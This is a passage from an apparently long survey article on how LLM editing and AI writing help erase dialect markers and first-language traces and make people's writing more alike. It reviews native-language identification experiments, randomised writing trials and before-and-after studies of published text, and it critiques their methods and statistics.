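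A reply is a new text, and a person answering a letter from Lagos need not write in Nigerian English, so these percentages don't measure erasure. Some features were also more common than others. The SAE list included the "-s" in "that helps", which almost any standard text will contain, while many of the others were rarer. The replies still showed a clear default, since British spelling appeared in 45 per cent of the British messages but only about 5 per cent of the replies.

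Native speakers rated ChatGPT's replies to eight less prestigious varieties of English as 25 per cent more demeaning and 19 per cent more stereotyping than its replies to standard American or British English. Asking GPT-3.5 to imitate the writer's style increased the stereotyping by about 9 per cent, and GPT-4's imitations scored another 18 per cent higher. One Nigerian speaker was glad that ChatGPT was almost "responding like people like me", but a Singaporean found its exaggerated Singlish "slightly cringeworthy".

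Requests for a regional variety can fail in a similar way when a model rewrites text. In Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues (2026), *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing*, the linguist Maria Kuteeva describes asking ChatGPT to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English. The result began "People wey dey do research", which resembles Nigerian Pidgin rather than the formal English of Nigerian universities. Christian Mair, another contributor, found that models could not even keep to British spelling for more than a few paragraphs.

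These are individual trials with unspecified or older models, but they suggest a problem with the preservation prompt. A Nigerian academic who asks a model to keep the text Nigerian may want a few local words and phrases in otherwise formal prose. A model that associates "Nigerian" with Pidgin could add features the writer never used. Navneet and colleagues' erasure rate counts only lost markers, so it would miss these additions.

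### Arabic and German

Arabic is a different test because its speakers use regional dialects in conversation and Modern Standard Arabic in most formal writing. A model that writes a report in the standard form is doing what most Arabic writers would do, so the informative cases are explicit requests for a dialect.

*Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026) tested 16 LLMs on translating English into 16 Arabic dialects. Most translated well into standard Arabic, but several often produced it even when the prompt asked for a dialect. Prompts written for a specific dialect generally helped a lot, which suggests that some of the models could write the dialects but needed clear instructions. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) uses activation steering to try to get models to write in Arabic dialects.

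Understanding a dialect seems to be easier for models than writing in one. Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, wrote matching conversations in standard Arabic and the dialects of 13 countries, then asked models to pick the culturally appropriate reply. GPT-5 was right 94.3 per cent of the time in standard Arabic and 94.8 per cent in dialect. Most of the smaller models did worse in dialect. One Arabic model, SILMA, fell from 78 to 72 per cent.

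*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) examined models' attitudes to dialect speakers rather than how models rewrite dialect. Every LLM tested linked speakers of seven regional dialects with negative traits. The bias was stronger when the prompt named the person as a dialect speaker than when it only showed a sentence in dialect. Telling a model where a writer comes from so that it will respect their dialect could therefore lead it to judge the writer more negatively.

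The Arabic translation study also found that COMET, a common automatic score for translations, tends to favour text close to Modern Standard Arabic and cannot penalise a translation for being in the wrong dialect. Scores that count matching words can underrate good translations, because Arabic dialects lack a fixed spelling and a good translation may share few exact words with the reference translation. Developers who use these scores to compare models could therefore choose one that ignores requests for a dialect.

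## Identifying a writer's first language before and after AI editing

Counting dialect markers detects only the loss of features that researchers chose to count. Native-language identification (NLI), which uses a classifier to predict a writer's first language (L1) from their text, avoids this limit. If the classifier becomes less accurate after an LLM edits the texts, the cues it relied on have weakened, although others may remain.

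Two studies from 2026 used NLI in this way. One edited learners' essays more and more freely. The other compared research abstracts from three periods, then had LLMs rewrite them.

### Three degrees of editing

Minimal correction fixes only errors in grammar, spelling and punctuation. Fluency editing also replaces correct but unusual wording to make the text sound more like a native speaker's. Paraphrasing rewrites sentences whether or not anything is wrong with them.

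Uluslu and colleagues tested all three on 450 essays from Write & Improve, a Cambridge collection of learners' writing. The essays averaged 193 words, with 50 each by speakers of Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Spanish and Turkish. Human experts had already made minimal corrections, and a system from *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) produced a second set automatically. GPT-4o-mini then edited the originals under each of two prompts. The first was to improve the grammar and fix errors, and it didn't limit what the model could change. The second was to make the text sound natural and fluent while keeping the meaning and tone.

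GPT-4o, with no special training for the task, guessed each writer's L1 from the nine languages and an "Other" option, and Qwen3.6-Plus did the same. Random guessing among the nine languages would be right 11 per cent of the time. The table's second column shows roughly how many word changes per 100 words separate each version from the experts' correction.

| Version | Distance from experts' correction | GPT-4o accuracy | Qwen3.6-Plus accuracy |
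|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.0 | 88.9% | 75.6% |
| Minimal correction by experts | – | 85.1% | 65.6% |
| Automatic minimal correction | 9.7 | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| Free LLM correction | 26.3 | 64.9% | 44.0% |
| LLM paraphrase | 54.2 | 28.7% | 25.3% |

The experts' corrections lowered GPT-4o's score by less than four points, or about 5 per cent of its advantage over chance. The free correction removed 31 per cent of that advantage and the paraphrase 77 per cent. So most of the cues GPT-4o used were not errors that a careful corrector would fix. Qwen3.6-Plus seems to have relied more on errors, since the experts' corrections removed about 15 per cent of its advantage.

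GPT-4o-mini also followed a request about grammar loosely. Its free corrections were twice as far from the experts' version as the learners' own drafts.

### One sentence at each stage

In one example, a Hindi speaker wrote "most of learners searches online method". All versions of the sentence open with "Every English learner", and the two minimal corrections are identical.

| Original | Minimal correction | Free LLM correction | Paraphrase |
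|---|---|---|---|
| searches the way how to learn english | searches for the way to learn English | searches for ways to learn English | seeks ways to improve their skills |
| while now a days | while nowadays | and nowadays | and nowadays |
| most of learners searches online method | most learners search for an online method | most learners look for online methods | most turn to online methods |

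The minimal correction fixes the errors but keeps "searches for the way", which is grammatical but not what most native speakers would write. Uluslu and colleagues suggest the learner's phrasing may come from a Hindi pattern that pairs a relative clause with a matching word in the main clause.

The free correction changes "the way" to "ways", "search" to "look" and "an online method" to "online methods", although correct grammar required none of these changes. The paraphrase also changes the content, because the learners now want to improve unspecified "skills" instead of learning English.

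Elsewhere in the essay, the free correction kept the learner's repeated "As we know" and the phrase "to live well in this world", and GPT-4o still identified the writer as a Hindi speaker. The paraphrase dropped one "As we know" and changed the other phrase to "navigating the world effectively", and GPT-4o's answer changed to "Chinese".

Minimal correction can leave errors in place. The learner wrote that English as a second language "is known as across word", and the automatic corrector didn't change it. Some of the traces that survive minimal correction are errors like this that the corrector could not repair, and a writer might well prefer the freer edit in those cases.

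In *The Cost of Perfect English*, Liu and Zhu (2026) measured what else heavy editing removes by having four LLMs polish 106 essays by Chinese-speaking students to the standard of "elite American/British academic discourse". An essay could keep its argument but lose most of the words that address or include the reader, such as "you" and "we", which fell from 17.2 per 1,000 words to between 1.9 and 4.6. Words that soften a claim, such as "perhaps", fell by half with Gemini 1.5 but rose slightly with DeepSeek. The prompt asked for a formal register, and the study had no essays by native speakers for comparison, so it can't show that these habits were specifically Chinese.

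### Why an unsure classifier answers "Spanish"

GPT-4o often classified paraphrased essays as "Spanish", whatever the writer's L1. It also chose "Other" more often than it had before paraphrasing, but less often than one might expect for texts that had lost so many cues. Uluslu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's training text contained a lot of English by Spanish speakers, so the model associates generic learner English with them. Qwen3.6-Plus, from a Chinese company, defaulted to "Chinese" instead. Since both models classified the same essays, these defaults must come largely from the models rather than from Spanish or Chinese features in the text.

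The fallback inflates GPT-4o's accuracy for Spanish speakers. Its scores for Hindi (46 per cent) and Chinese (40 per cent) are more likely to reflect real traces of the writer's first language, perhaps including cultural anecdotes. Accuracy for the other six languages averaged about 21 per cent.

GPT-4o was also overconfident. On the paraphrases, it gave its chosen answer an average probability of 56 per cent but was right only 29 per cent of the time.

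A better method might find more in the same texts. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, do not ask the model for an answer. They tell it that a learner with a given L1 wrote the text, then add up the log-probabilities it assigns to the words of the essay:

score(L1) = Σ log P(token | stated L1, earlier tokens)

They repeat this for each language and choose the language with the highest score. If Hindi speakers write "As we know" more often than others, the model should give the phrase a higher probability when the prompt mentions Hindi.

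With Llama 3.1 70B, this method correctly identified the L1 of 92.0 per cent of the writers of the same 450 essays. With the smaller 8B model, asking directly was only about half as accurate as scoring the text. A low score can therefore result from how researchers question a model, as well as from a lack of L1 traces in the text. The researchers tested the method only on unedited texts, but it might also recover more than 28.7 per cent of L1s from the paraphrases.

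### Research abstracts from three periods

Published researchers make fewer obvious errors than learners, and reviewers and editors have usually seen their text. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano investigated whether traces of a writer's first language in such text have weakened over time. They trained two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, on 1,600 arXiv abstracts from 1999 to 2021 and tested them on 1,200 abstracts from the ACL Anthology, a collection of papers on language technology. The test set had 50 abstracts from each of three periods for each of eight groups of authors: American, British, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

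The researchers inferred these authors' first languages because nobody had recorded them. They used an LLM to list the two most likely countries of origin for each author's name, and labeled the author only if one of those countries matched that of the author's institution. A paper's first, second and last authors all had to have the same label. This excludes many people, such as a British researcher with an Indian name, and can still mislabel someone with a Chinese name who grew up speaking English.

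Accuracy fell from 72.8 to 65.0 and then 63.3 per cent with Qwen3, and from 71.8 to 62.8 and then 59.0 per cent with Gemma 3. For both models, only the first fall was statistically significant. Utami and Sasano conclude that writing began to grow more alike before LLMs, around the time Google introduced neural machine translation in 2016.

Their results for separate groups suggest a different explanation. The table shows the percentage of each group's abstracts that the classifiers labelled correctly, with Qwen3 first and Gemma 3 second. The last row averages the six groups that write English as a second language (L2).

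| Authors | Up to 2015 | 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 70 / 72 | 50 / 48 | 80 / 72 |
| British | 56 / 52 | 32 / 30 | 28 / 16 |
| Six L2 groups | 76 / 75 | 72 / 71 | 66 / 67 |

Nearly two thirds of the first fall in accuracy comes from American and British authors, who had no need to translate their papers into English. For the L2 groups, accuracy fell by about four points in the first step and by three to five in the second. Either fall alone could be due to chance, since each average is based on 300 abstracts, some of them duplicates. The fall of eight to ten points over the whole span is probably real. The second step is hidden in the overall figures because the classifiers became much better at recognising American authors, or at least gave that answer more often.

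(The overall accuracies also differ slightly from the averages of the group results, which are 64.0 per cent for Qwen3 in the middle period and 61.5 per cent for Gemma 3 in the last. Using those averages would make the overall second fall even smaller.)

Changes in subject matter could explain part of the decline. The classifiers read titles as well as abstracts, and the paper doesn't describe masking the names of languages or places, a step Uluslu and colleagues took. An abstract about Japanese grammar is a strong hint that its authors are Japanese. If researchers later wrote more about methods and less about their own languages, the classifiers would have fewer such hints even if nobody's English had changed. Utami and Sasano acknowledge that shifts in topic may have affected their results.

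### Machine translation before LLMs

Machine translation could still have weakened some L1 traces. An author who drafts a paper in Japanese and translates it by machine doesn't have to compose the English sentences, so the usual learner's errors don't arise. But the timing is hard to test with periods this long. According to *Validation of the Reliability of Machine Translation for a Medical Article*, the neural translator DeepL appeared in August 2017 but did not handle Japanese until March 2020. A year-by-year comparison could show whether abstracts in each group changed soon after good tools for their language became available.

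Human editors are another possible cause. Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023) surveyed 908 environmental scientists in *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*. In most of the non-native groups, researchers had someone check the English in at least three quarters of their papers, and Japanese researchers tended to pay a professional service.

Machine translation also leaves its own traces, which can reveal the source language. Murauer, Tschuggnall and Specht (2021), in *On the Influence of Machine Translation on Language Origin Obfuscation*, translated sentences from nine languages into English with Google's and Microsoft's systems. They trained classifiers on the output to identify the source language or recognise untranslated English. With texts of up to 50 words, accuracy was 34 per cent for Google and 44 per cent for Microsoft, compared with 10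 per cent for guessing. With texts of more than 1,000 words, it exceeded 99 per cent.

Some of this success may come from local names and topics, because the sentences came from each language's own websites, news and Wikipedia articles. But the experiment trained classifiers on texts that a machine had already processed, which neither 2026 study did. The rewriting study by Sourati and colleagues didn't do this either.

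### Chinese, French and British authors

Chinese authors remained easy to identify. With Gemma 3, the F1 score for Chinese authors, which also counts false "Chinese" labels as errors, rose from 0.81 in the first period to 0.89 in the last, while with Qwen3 it barely changed. Utami and Sasano suggest that Chinese researchers use domestic LLMs, which may edit English differently from American ones.

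Interviews in *Linguistic challenges of writing papers in English for scholarly publication* offer some support. The Chinese academics interviewed preferred Baidu and Youdao for translation and used Google Translate and ChatGPT less. But some of them wrote whole papers in Chinese and translated them by machine, so it is hard to reconcile the classifiers' continued success with the idea that machine translation removes L1 traces. The tools may have left distinctively Chinese patterns in the English, or the classifiers may have recognised Chinese topics.

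For French, F1 fell slightly with Qwen3 (0.70 to 0.69) but rose with Gemma 3 (0.67 to 0.72). Utami and Sasano mention French-made language models and the similarity of French to English as possible reasons, but they have no evidence of which tools the writers used.

Korean is a less obvious exception because its F1 score fell, even though the share of Korean abstracts that Qwen3 recognised rose from 76 to 98 per cent. The score fell because Qwen3 also labelled many other abstracts Korean, and by the last period fewer than half of the abstracts it called Korean were by Koreans. Qwen3 had come to use "Korean" as a fallback answer, much as GPT-4o used "Spanish".

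Recognition declined most clearly for British English. Gemma 3 recognised 52 per cent of British abstracts in the first period but only 16 per cent in the last, and labelled most of the others American. British authors are native speakers, so correction of learners' errors cannot explain the decline. Spelling may account for some of it, since changing "analyse" to "analyze" removes an easy cue.

### Rewriting the same abstracts

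Utami and Sasano held topic and author constant by having Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o rewrite the abstracts. They never used a model to classify its own rewrites. F1 fell by 0.15 to 0.35 in all twelve combinations of period, rewriter and classifier. For the oldest abstracts, Qwen3's F1 dropped from 0.73 to 0.46 on GPT-4o's rewrites and to 0.37 on Gemma 3's.

In the GPT-4o test, recognition fell most for British authors. Qwen3 recognised 56 per cent of the oldest British abstracts before rewriting but only 11 per cent afterwards. The share of Chinese abstracts it recognised fell from 92 to 53 per cent.

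These falls in accuracy are much larger than the change between the last two periods, but the two results are compatible. Rewriting abstracts from the middle period with GPT-4o lowered accuracy by about 20 points. Liang and colleagues, whom Utami and Sasano cite, estimate that LLMs had modified about 22 per cent of the content of computer science papers. If the same share of abstracts had been rewritten this way, average accuracy would fall by only about four points, which could easily go undetected in a test of 400 abstracts per period.

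The paper averages the results of its three rewriting prompts, so the test cannot show how much a light edit removes. One prompt asked for proofreading, one for corrections to grammar, spelling and phrasing, and one for a rewrite to the standard of a high-quality publication. The average loss was large even though two of the three requests were fairly modest, which fits the finding by Uluslu and colleagues that an LLM asked to fix grammar removes far more L1 traces than a minimal corrector does.

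In a third experiment, reported in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o polish abstracts from 2020 by Chinese authors and by authors in the United States and Britain. On 21 measures of vocabulary and grammar, both groups moved in broadly the same direction, towards longer words and simpler sentences, and the gaps between them largely remained. A shared shift like this can cause a classifier trained on unpolished text to make errors.

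However, those gaps may have little to do with first language. In the collections Lin and colleagues sampled, 59 per cent of the American and British papers were in the social sciences, compared with 11 per cent of the Chinese ones. Polishing a sociology abstract doesn't make it read like a physics abstract, so differences between fields would remain whether or not polishing removed traces of the writer's first language.

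### Asking for a lighter edit

More precise instructions can help writers correct their English while keeping more of their own phrasing. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on sentences mostly from learners' essays. With a prompt that asked only for grammar and spelling fixes, often more than half of a model's changes were ones that human annotators had not made. Telling the models to make minimal edits and not to paraphrase reduced unnecessary changes, but they also missed more errors.

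Karpo and Chernodub's best prompt listed what to correct and what to leave alone, and included an example that needed no change. They also sent several sentences at once, which made the models edit less. With this prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.3 on a measure that penalises unnecessary changes more than missed errors, against 78.7 for the best specially trained system. They did not test whether traces of the writers' first languages survived. But Uluslu and colleagues used the same specially trained system, and after its corrections GPT-4o could still identify 84 per cent of their writers' first languages.

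## Randomised experiments with people who write with AI

Writers with access to an LLM can ignore its suggestions, edit them or not use it at all, so their finished text may change less than the rewriting experiments imply. It may also change more if a suggestion influences what they write next.

Researchers decide at random who gets the AI tool. With enough participants, the groups are alike on average in everything else, so a difference between their texts must come from access to the AI. Comparing people who choose to use AI with people who don't would not show its effect, because the two groups may have written differently to begin with.

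### Indian and American writers

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) used this design with 60 Indians and 58 Americans, each of whom had lived in one country since birth. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity, and festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned participants to write alone (24 Indians and 29 Americans) or with suggestions from GPT-4o (36 Indians and 29 Americans). Whenever a writer in the AI group paused, a suggestion of up to ten words appeared in grey after the cursor. Writers pressed tab to accept it or kept typing to dismiss it.

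The writers accepted only 12 per cent of the suggestions, but these made up an average of 53 per cent of the finished text for Indians and 42 per cent for Americans.

Agarwal and colleagues compared every pair of texts on the same topic by embedding similarity. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, a rise of 0.44 standard deviations. Similarity within each country also rose, by 0.26 standard deviations among Indians and 0.33 among Americans. The larger rise between countries is consistent with the two groups converging, but the researchers did not test whether it differed from the other two rises by more than chance.

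The reported significance also overstates the strength of the evidence. The test of similarity between countries treated 6,960 pairs of texts as separate observations, although only 118 people wrote the texts and one unusual essay affects dozens of pairs.

The researchers then trained classifiers to tell Indian texts from American ones. They trained and tested one on unassisted texts and another on texts written with AI. This avoids the main weakness of the trait experiment by Sourati and colleagues, whose classifiers were not trained on any rewritten texts. Lower accuracy here therefore means that the two countries' texts were harder to separate, at least for this kind of classifier.

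| Texts | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Always naming the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four topics | 90.6% | 83.5% | 55% |
| Emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% | 55% |

When people wrote with AI, the classifier could still identify most texts, but on the emails it did little better than answering "Indian" every time. The email test was small, with 53 unassisted emails and 65 assisted ones, but chance alone would rarely produce a 23-point drop.

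Agarwal and colleagues measured how far each group's writing moved towards the other's by comparing AI-assisted texts from one country with unassisted texts from the other. AI brought Indian texts closer to unassisted American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American texts closer to unassisted Indian writing by 0.12. Indians also used more AI text, which could explain part of the difference. If the shift is proportional to the share of AI text, it would still be larger for a fully AI-written Indian text (about 0.42) than for an American one (0.29). The researchers did not test this difference for significance.

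### Style or subject matter

Some of the convergence could come from the topics people chose. The first food that GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. None of the Indians who wrote without AI chose sushi, but three of the 36 who wrote with it did. The share of Indians who chose an Indian public figure was 54 per cent without AI and 44 per cent with it, while the share who chose Christmas barely differed. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and most writers ignored the first suggestion and kept their own choice.

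The AI may have had more influence on how they described it. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, with AI, called the festival "a time for family gatherings and joyous celebrations". An unassisted essay on biryani described the Malabar style, with nutmeg, raita and a date chutney, while an assisted one praised its "rich flavors and spices". Different people wrote these essays, so some of the contrast comes from the writers themselves. Agarwal and colleagues also overstate the contrast. They report that details such as firecrackers were absent from the assisted Diwali essays, but their own example mentions fireworks and diyas (small oil lamps).

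The researchers tried several ways to separate style from content. In one, they gave the classifier only a few randomly chosen numbers from each embedding, reasoning that so few could hardly encode a particular food or festival. The classifier was still less accurate on text written with AI. But an embedding spreads information about content across all its numbers, so even a few random ones carry some of it, and this test doesn't isolate style.

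The emails are better evidence because everyone made the same request and the most common suggestions were stock phrases such as "finds you well". Their content still differed somewhat, since people gave their own reasons for needing leave. An email about an Indian wedding might be easy to tell from one about an American wedding, however it was worded.

Lexical diversity is the only direct measure of form. Without AI, the Indians' type-token ratio was 0.41 standard deviations below the Americans'. With AI, it rose to the American level, while the Americans' ratio did not change. Grammar correction probably did not cause the wider convergence, because the number of errors counted by a grammar checker fell by similar amounts in both countries.

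None of these measures counts features of Indian English, so the trial can't show whether writers who can refuse suggestions lose as many dialect markers as texts rewritten by a model do. Counting "kindly" and similar forms in the emails would be a first step towards finding out.

### Time saved by each group

AI cut the average time per text from 278 to 180 seconds for Indians and from 232 to 161 seconds for Americans. Indians saved slightly more time, but the difference was not significant.

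Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Americans benefited more, because Americans gained more productivity per suggestion. This gain is a writer's words per second divided by the number of suggestions the writer accepted. It therefore depends partly on how fast people type their own words, and the Americans were already faster without AI. They would score higher even if each suggestion saved both groups the same amount of time.

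The researchers also report that Indians had to modify suggestions more often, in 63.5 per cent of texts against 59.4 per cent. But they tested this difference on 100 random resamples of the data for each country and treated each resample as new evidence. With only 260 assisted texts, a gap of four points could easily be chance. Indians also accepted more suggestions, so they had more to modify.

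### A base model and a tuned model

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) reports an older experiment in which 38 experienced writers produced 300 short argumentative essays. Each writer worked under three conditions: alone, with the base model GPT-3, and with InstructGPT, a model tuned on human feedback. When writing with a model, they had to request suggestions at least five times per essay but didn't have to accept any. Each model supplied about a third of the text in the essays written with it.

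The researchers had another model reduce each essay to its key points and measured how much the wording of those points overlapped between essays. The average was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was significant. In the essays themselves, the share of five-word sequences that repeated an earlier one grew from 0.9 to 2.3 per cent with InstructGPT. Many of the repeated phrases came from the essay questions, such as "to focus on animal welfare", so this measure does not reflect style alone.

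InstructGPT seems to have had this effect mainly through the text it supplied. When it offered five continuations, they resembled each other more than GPT-3's did. The parts that people typed themselves were no more repetitive than when they wrote alone.

The experiment fits the idea that tuning narrows a model's style, but it does not show which stage of tuning is responsible. InstructGPT had learned from both example answers and people's preferences, and in the later tests of Olmo 3 the examples accounted for more of the loss of variety. GPT-3, a base model, also raised the overlap slightly, by about a third as much as InstructGPT, so the experiment does not prove that base models are harmless.

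### Light use, heavy use and finished drafts

Random assignment determines who can use a tool, but not how much they use it. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five wrote alone, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. The researchers classed 28 of the 55 as light users, meaning the model wrote less than 40 per cent of their essay, and 12 of these light users refused to let it write any.

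The other 27 were heavy users. Compared with the control group, they used about half as many pronouns and a third more adjectives, and the share whose essays took neither side was 69 per cent higher. They felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as people who had written alone. The light users' essays and ratings resembled those of the control group.

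Heavy users chose to rely on the model, so the comparison with them is not randomised. People with weak opinions might have relied on it more often, and would have written more neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. If light users were neutral as often as the control group, the 69 per cent increase would shrink to about 34 per cent across everyone with access.

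Abdulhai and colleagues also conclude that heavy use made essays more alike, because heavy users' essays form a tight cluster in a plot of the essays' embeddings. The plotting method, t-SNE, distorts distances, so a cluster's tightness is a poor measure of similarity.

Researchers can avoid self-selection by randomising the amount of help. Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (*Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, 2026) randomly assigned 24 students to have no chatbot access, three prompts or unlimited prompts. Essays were closer to the chatbot's answers when students had unlimited prompts than when they had three. But the three-prompt chatbot was also instructed to give general guidance in short replies, so it supplied less text to copy. With only eight students in each group, the researchers made no claims of statistical significance.

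Seeing an AI suggestion can affect a writer's wording even if the writer doesn't use it. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people wrote with and without an AI suggestion in view. When they could see the suggestion, their texts shared slightly more words with it (0.108 against 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1) and more grammatical patterns. Similarity in meaning did not rise significantly. The effect came mostly from an analytical task in which the AI gave a complete answer. In a creative task, where the AI offered only a starting point, neither wording nor grammar was significantly closer to the suggestion.

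Writing styles converged most when people began with a complete AI draft. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, 81 people worked on texts in which they wanted to sound like themselves, such as wedding vows and apologies. They wrote some texts alone and edited an AI draft for others, as randomly assigned. Measured with an embedding trained to recognise authors, different people's edited drafts were 1.42 standard deviations more alike than the texts they wrote alone.

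Editing restored some variety to the drafts, but each person's edited drafts still resembled other people's edited drafts more than that person's own unassisted writing. The participants didn't seem to notice, and rated the edited drafts as no less representative of their style than what they had written alone.

### Native and non-native writers

Most of these trials cannot show whether AI affects some groups more than others. Padmakumar and He recruited only native English speakers, as did Abdulhai and colleagues, and Christenson and colleagues required native-level fluency. This removes a source of random variation but excludes second-language writers.

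Like the trial with Indians and Americans, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* compares subgroups, in this case native and non-native English writers. Participants made up metaphors and explained them. They were randomly assigned to work alone, to receive AI suggestions for both the metaphor and the explanation, or to think of a metaphor first and receive AI help only with the explanation. The table shows each metaphor's average similarity to the rest of its set, so a lower number means more variety.

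| Help from AI | Native writers | Non-native writers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Metaphor and explanation | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Explanation only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Without AI, the non-native writers' metaphors were more varied than the native writers'. When AI supplied the ideas, metaphors became less varied in both groups, and the gap between the groups was no longer significant. But a direct test of whether the gap had changed was not significant either (p = 0.28), so these results do not show that AI erased the difference between native and non-native writers.

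AI help with only the explanation had no detectable effect on the variety of the metaphors. But when the researchers measured each metaphor together with its explanation, the texts were significantly more alike than those written without AI. They conclude that this kind of help preserves ideas but pushes their expression towards a common style. That is plausible, but an AI-written explanation can also add similar content to different metaphors.

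Non-native writers in the two AI groups could work in their own language and have the AI translate the result, and 84 of 228 did. Their metaphors were slightly more varied than those of non-native writers who used English. But the writers chose which language to use, so the difference may be due to the kind of people who chose each one.

### The average across studies

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average increase in similarity at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, the average AI-assisted piece is more like the others than about 63 per cent of unassisted pieces are. With no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

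This average measures similarity in ideas more than in style, because the review defines homogenisation as a loss of diversity in meaning. In many experiments in this field, people receive ideas and choose the wording themselves. In Doshi and Hauser (2024), for instance, writers could ask GPT-4 for story ideas, so two stories could become more alike even if the writers wrote every sentence themselves.

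*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport. There was no strong evidence of a difference between writing, visual art and very open tasks such as listing uses for a paperclip. Some of the evidence came from essays and artworks published before and after AI tools became common, not from randomised experiments.

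An earlier review, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), put the loss of diversity at 0.86 standard deviations, more than twice as much. Both reviews found a loss, but its size evidently depends a great deal on which studies and measures are included. In the writing trials, the rise in similarity also varied widely, from about 0.3 standard deviations within each country when people accepted short suggestions to 1.42 when they edited a complete draft. These two figures come from different kinds of embedding, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how much the type of help matters.

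### After people stop using AI

If AI makes texts more alike only by supplying words, the effect should end when people stop using it. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested this prediction with 61 students in Beijing. On the first day, all the students listed unusual uses for everyday objects and solved product-design problems without ChatGPT. For the next five days, a randomly chosen group could use it. On days 7 and 30, everyone worked without it again.

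On the first day, the two groups' answers were about equally varied, with an average similarity of 0.35 in the group that would later use ChatGPT and 0.36 in the control group. The ChatGPT group's answers were more alike while they had the tool. On day 30, when everyone listed uses for a sponge, their average similarity was still higher, at 0.39 against 0.33 for the control group, although their advantage in creativity had mostly disappeared.

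The day-30 result comes from one short task with about 30 people per group. Similarity is again measured between pairs, so a few students with the same favourite ideas could raise their group's average. Dolan reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of persistence across studies but call the evidence preliminary because few studies tested it.

A list of uses for a sponge contains very little style, so these results are better evidence about ideas than about writing. The evidence on wording is mixed. Yakura and colleagues found that a chatbot's word choices carried over for a few minutes, but Contractor and Reyes found almost no effect after a week. None of these experiments checked whether dialect features or traces of a writer's first language returned once people wrote without AI.

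## Published text before and after ChatGPT

Experiments with volunteers last a few minutes or days. If LLMs are changing written language more widely, published text should also have changed since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Researchers can compare millions of texts from before and after that date, but nobody randomly assigned writers to use AI, so other changes in those years can look like effects of AI.

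### Stories, local news and research abstracts

Sourati and colleagues collected 318,490 stories from a Reddit writing forum, 379,583 articles from Patch, a network of local news sites in the United States, and 80,238 arXiv abstracts on language processing and computer vision. The news articles run from January 2018 to November 2023, and the other two collections continue for another year. For each month, the researchers calculated how much the texts varied on each of their five features of vocabulary and grammar, then averaged the five variances.

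Their first analysis is a form of interrupted time series. It fits a straight line to the variance in the months before ChatGPT's release and extends that line into the following months. It then estimates whether the variance jumped from the line at the release and whether its slope changed afterwards. The slopes in the table are changes in variance per unit of time, on the paper's own scale.

| Collection | Slope before | Jump at release | Slope after | Did AI use predict variance? |
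|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | −0.0008 | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.0022 | Yes (p = 0.036) |
| Reddit stories | −0.0002 (not significant) | +0.42 (not significant) | −0.0023 | Yes (p = 0.002) |
| Patch news | +0.0003 | −1.41 | −0.0019 | No (p = 0.114) |

In all three collections, the slope became significantly more negative after ChatGPT's release, though the change for Patch was only just significant (p = 0.049). The variance of arXiv abstracts had been falling since at least 2018, and after the release it fell nearly three times as fast.

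Neither arXiv nor Reddit shows an immediate drop, which makes sense if people took time to adopt ChatGPT. The sudden drop at Patch is harder to connect with ChatGPT, because few local reporters could have been using it in its first weeks. A change in Patch's contributors or the kinds of articles it ran might explain the drop better.

The last column comes from a Granger test, which checks whether earlier AI use and earlier variance together predict a month's variance better than earlier variance alone. A positive result doesn't prove causation, because a third factor could affect AI use first and variance later. The researchers estimated AI use with Binoculars, a detector that labels a text as AI-written when its wording is unusually predictable to a language model.

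The Patch result may simply reflect a lack of data. The test used the previous 20 months of both series, so it had to estimate about 40 coefficients from about 50 months of news. Sourati and colleagues suggest instead that professional editing may have protected Patch from homogenisation. But they chose Patch partly because it regulates its writers less than larger outlets do, and it is the only collection whose variance dropped immediately.

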